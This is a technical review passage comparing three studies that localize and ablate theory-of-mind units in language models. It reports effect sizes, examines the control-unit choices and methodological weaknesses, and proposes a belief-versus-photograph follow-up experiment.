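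The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation to check that the selected units were reliable. With the simple selection, the units distinguished new target items from new control items in at least eight of the ten rounds. With the conjunctive selection they did so in five to seven, so the stricter contrast gave less repeatable units. A coding error kept one of the three conjunctive localizers out of this check.

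### How large the effects were

Tsvilodub and colleagues removed the units picked by each of eight localizers and tested each model on 19 to 24 sets of questions about theory of mind and pragmatics. As a control, they removed the same number of units with t-values close to zero. They report effects from a type of regression that normally gives results in log-odds. In the first and last columns of numbers, a positive value means accuracy fell. In the middle column, it means removing the selected units lowered accuracy more than removing the control units did.

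| Localizer | Fall on theory-of-mind tests | Fall beyond that of control units | Fall on language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game beliefs | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Latent beliefs, simple | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Latent beliefs, conjunctive | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| All four sets together | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Moral intent | 0.19 | −0.11 | 0.08 |
| Communicative intent, simple | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
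| Latent beliefs and communicative intent, conjunctive | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Communicative intent, conjunctive | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

With the average effect, removing the selected units would lower a model that scores 70% when intact to about 64.5%. Removing the control units, which were chosen for not responding to the contrast, would lower it to about 65.9%, a difference of only 1.4 points. The interval for this difference, 0.02 to 0.11 in log-odds, excludes zero. The results for pragmatic reasoning were nearly the same, with an average fall of 0.30 in log-odds, 0.07 more than for the control units.

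Only the first three localizers beat their controls, and the third did only marginally. The average depends almost entirely on the first, the game-belief localizer. Without it, the mean difference from the control units falls from 0.06 to less than 0.01.

The game-belief result is worth taking seriously because its two conditions share the same stories and the effect is large. A model that scores 70% when intact would fall to about 56% with the selected units removed, compared with 68% with the control units removed. But this was also the only localizer whose units, when removed, credibly lowered scores on the language tests, which cover grammar and whether one sentence follows from another. The questions in the two conditions also differ in more than whether they concern beliefs. In the published example, the answer about beliefs is a clause such as "Nora is trying to cheat him", while the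 answer about the outcome is a sum of money, so a unit's activity just before the answer could be related to producing a number.

In 13 of the models, Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested entity tracking, in which the model is given the contents of several boxes and must output what is in one of them. This task doesn't involve anyone's mental states. Yet for most localizers, including latent beliefs and game beliefs, removing the selected units lowered scores on entity tracking more than on any other kind of test, including analogies. The researchers suggest that theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning may rely partly on shared entity tracking. The results are also compatible with a simpler explanation, that the localizers mostly found units that track where things are. A model needs such units to follow a story in which someone moves keys from a bowl to a drawer, whether or not it represents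 anyone's beliefs.

### Why the three studies differ

| | AlKhamissi and colleagues | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimuli | 10 belief and 10 photograph stories | The same 20 stories | 14 conditions with 100 items each |
| Activation used | Average over all tokens | Average over all tokens | Last token before the answer |
| Selection | Top 1% by t | Top 1% by t | Significant units, at most 1%, by absolute t |
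| Control units | Random, 3 draws | Random, 15 draws, and lowest t | t closest to zero |
| Models tested for theory of mind | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| Test questions | ToMi | ToMi and two other false-belief sets | 19 to 24 sets per model, including pragmatics |
| Scoring | More probable answer | Letter the model writes | Most probable answer, adjusted for length |
| Reported result | Effect in 4 models | No significant effect | Small average effect |

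The choice of models could explain much of the disagreement between the first two studies. Jamaa and colleagues tested only one of the four models in which AlKhamissi and colleagues found an effect, Llama 3.1 8B. Five of their 11 models belonged to the Qwen 2.5 family, and AlKhamissi and colleagues had found no effect in the two Qwen 2.5 models they tested. Jamaa and colleagues also reported averages, and the average over AlKhamissi and colleagues' ten models wasn't significant either, so the two sets of results on theory of mind may not conflict at all.

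Tsvilodub and colleagues could detect a smaller effect because they had more stories, models and test questions. Their control units may also have been easier to beat than the bottom units of Jamaa and colleagues, which responded strongly to the contrast in the opposite direction. The scoring probably matters too, because a model can fail in more ways when it has to write a letter than when the researcher reads its answer from its probabilities. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed.

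### Checking the claim step by step

The first difficulty with claiming that language models contain a theory-of-mind network is the concept of theory of mind itself. The two 2025 studies reduced it to false beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues covered seven parts of it, including desires, emotions and intentions, and their localizers did not all pick out the same kind of network. The units for communicative intent were concentrated in the last layers, and those for latent beliefs in the middle and later layers. According to the paper, the corresponding tasks activate the same brain region in people. Without a similar overlap in the models, there is little reason to speak of a single network.

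The contrasts improved greatly from the first study to the last, but none of the three studies reports an item analysis like the one Dodell-Feder and colleagues ran on the original stories, although 1,400 items would be enough for a much better one.

All three studies chose units with one set of material and tested them with another, so that step was independent. Circularity came in at other steps. AlKhamissi and colleagues grouped models by their results. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested each model only on question sets where the intact model had scored above chance, then used that same score as the baseline. This selection probably slightly exaggerates the drop in score after any ablation. The comparison with control units avoids this problem, which is another reason to rely on the 0.06 rather than the 0.25.

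None of the studies applied its localizer to a null model, such as a copy of the network with random weights. Such a copy couldn't be used to test the ablations, because it can't answer the questions, but it would show how strong the evidence from new items is. Units in a random network might also distinguish new belief stories from new control stories, because the two kinds of story contain different words.

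The evidence on selectivity is mostly unfavourable. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested their language units on arithmetic, code and several kinds of scrambled text, but ran no comparable tests on the theory-of-mind units. No study measured how often the theory-of-mind units are active in ordinary text unrelated to minds. Nobody could yet infer from the activity of these units that a model was reasoning about someone's beliefs.

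All three studies intervened on the models, and the results support the claim that in some models, some units chosen with belief stories matter more for belief questions than the comparison units do. They don't show that the units are specific to beliefs, given the results for the arithmetic units and the boxes. None of the studies matched its control units to the chosen units by activation size. Self-repair could also have hidden part of the effect, because each study removed the chosen units only once and didn't look for backups.

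### The missing photograph questions

The most informative next experiment would be easy to run. The localizer in the first two studies contrasts beliefs with photographs, and the third used photographs as one of its controls, but none of the three reports how well the damaged models answer questions about photographs. A researcher could put both into one story. Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and a camera in the hall takes a picture as he goes out. Then Mia moves the keys to a drawer. There are three questions to ask:

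| Question | Answer | What the model has to track |
|---|---|---|
| Where will Tom look for his keys? | Bowl | A person's outdated belief |
| Where are the keys in the picture? | Bowl | An outdated picture |
| Where are the keys now? | Drawer | The object |

She would write a few thousand such stories with varied wording and use half of them to find units that distinguish the first question from the second. She would then remove those units and ask all three questions about the other half of the stories. For comparison, she would remove the same number of other units with activations of similar size.

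If the units track objects, all three scores should fall. If they distinguish any outdated version of events from the present one, the first two should fall and the third should not. The first score should fall alone only if the units are specific to beliefs. Even then, she would need to repeat the test with stories about desires or moral blame, because a set of units that handles only false beliefs about where things are would be much less than a theory of mind.
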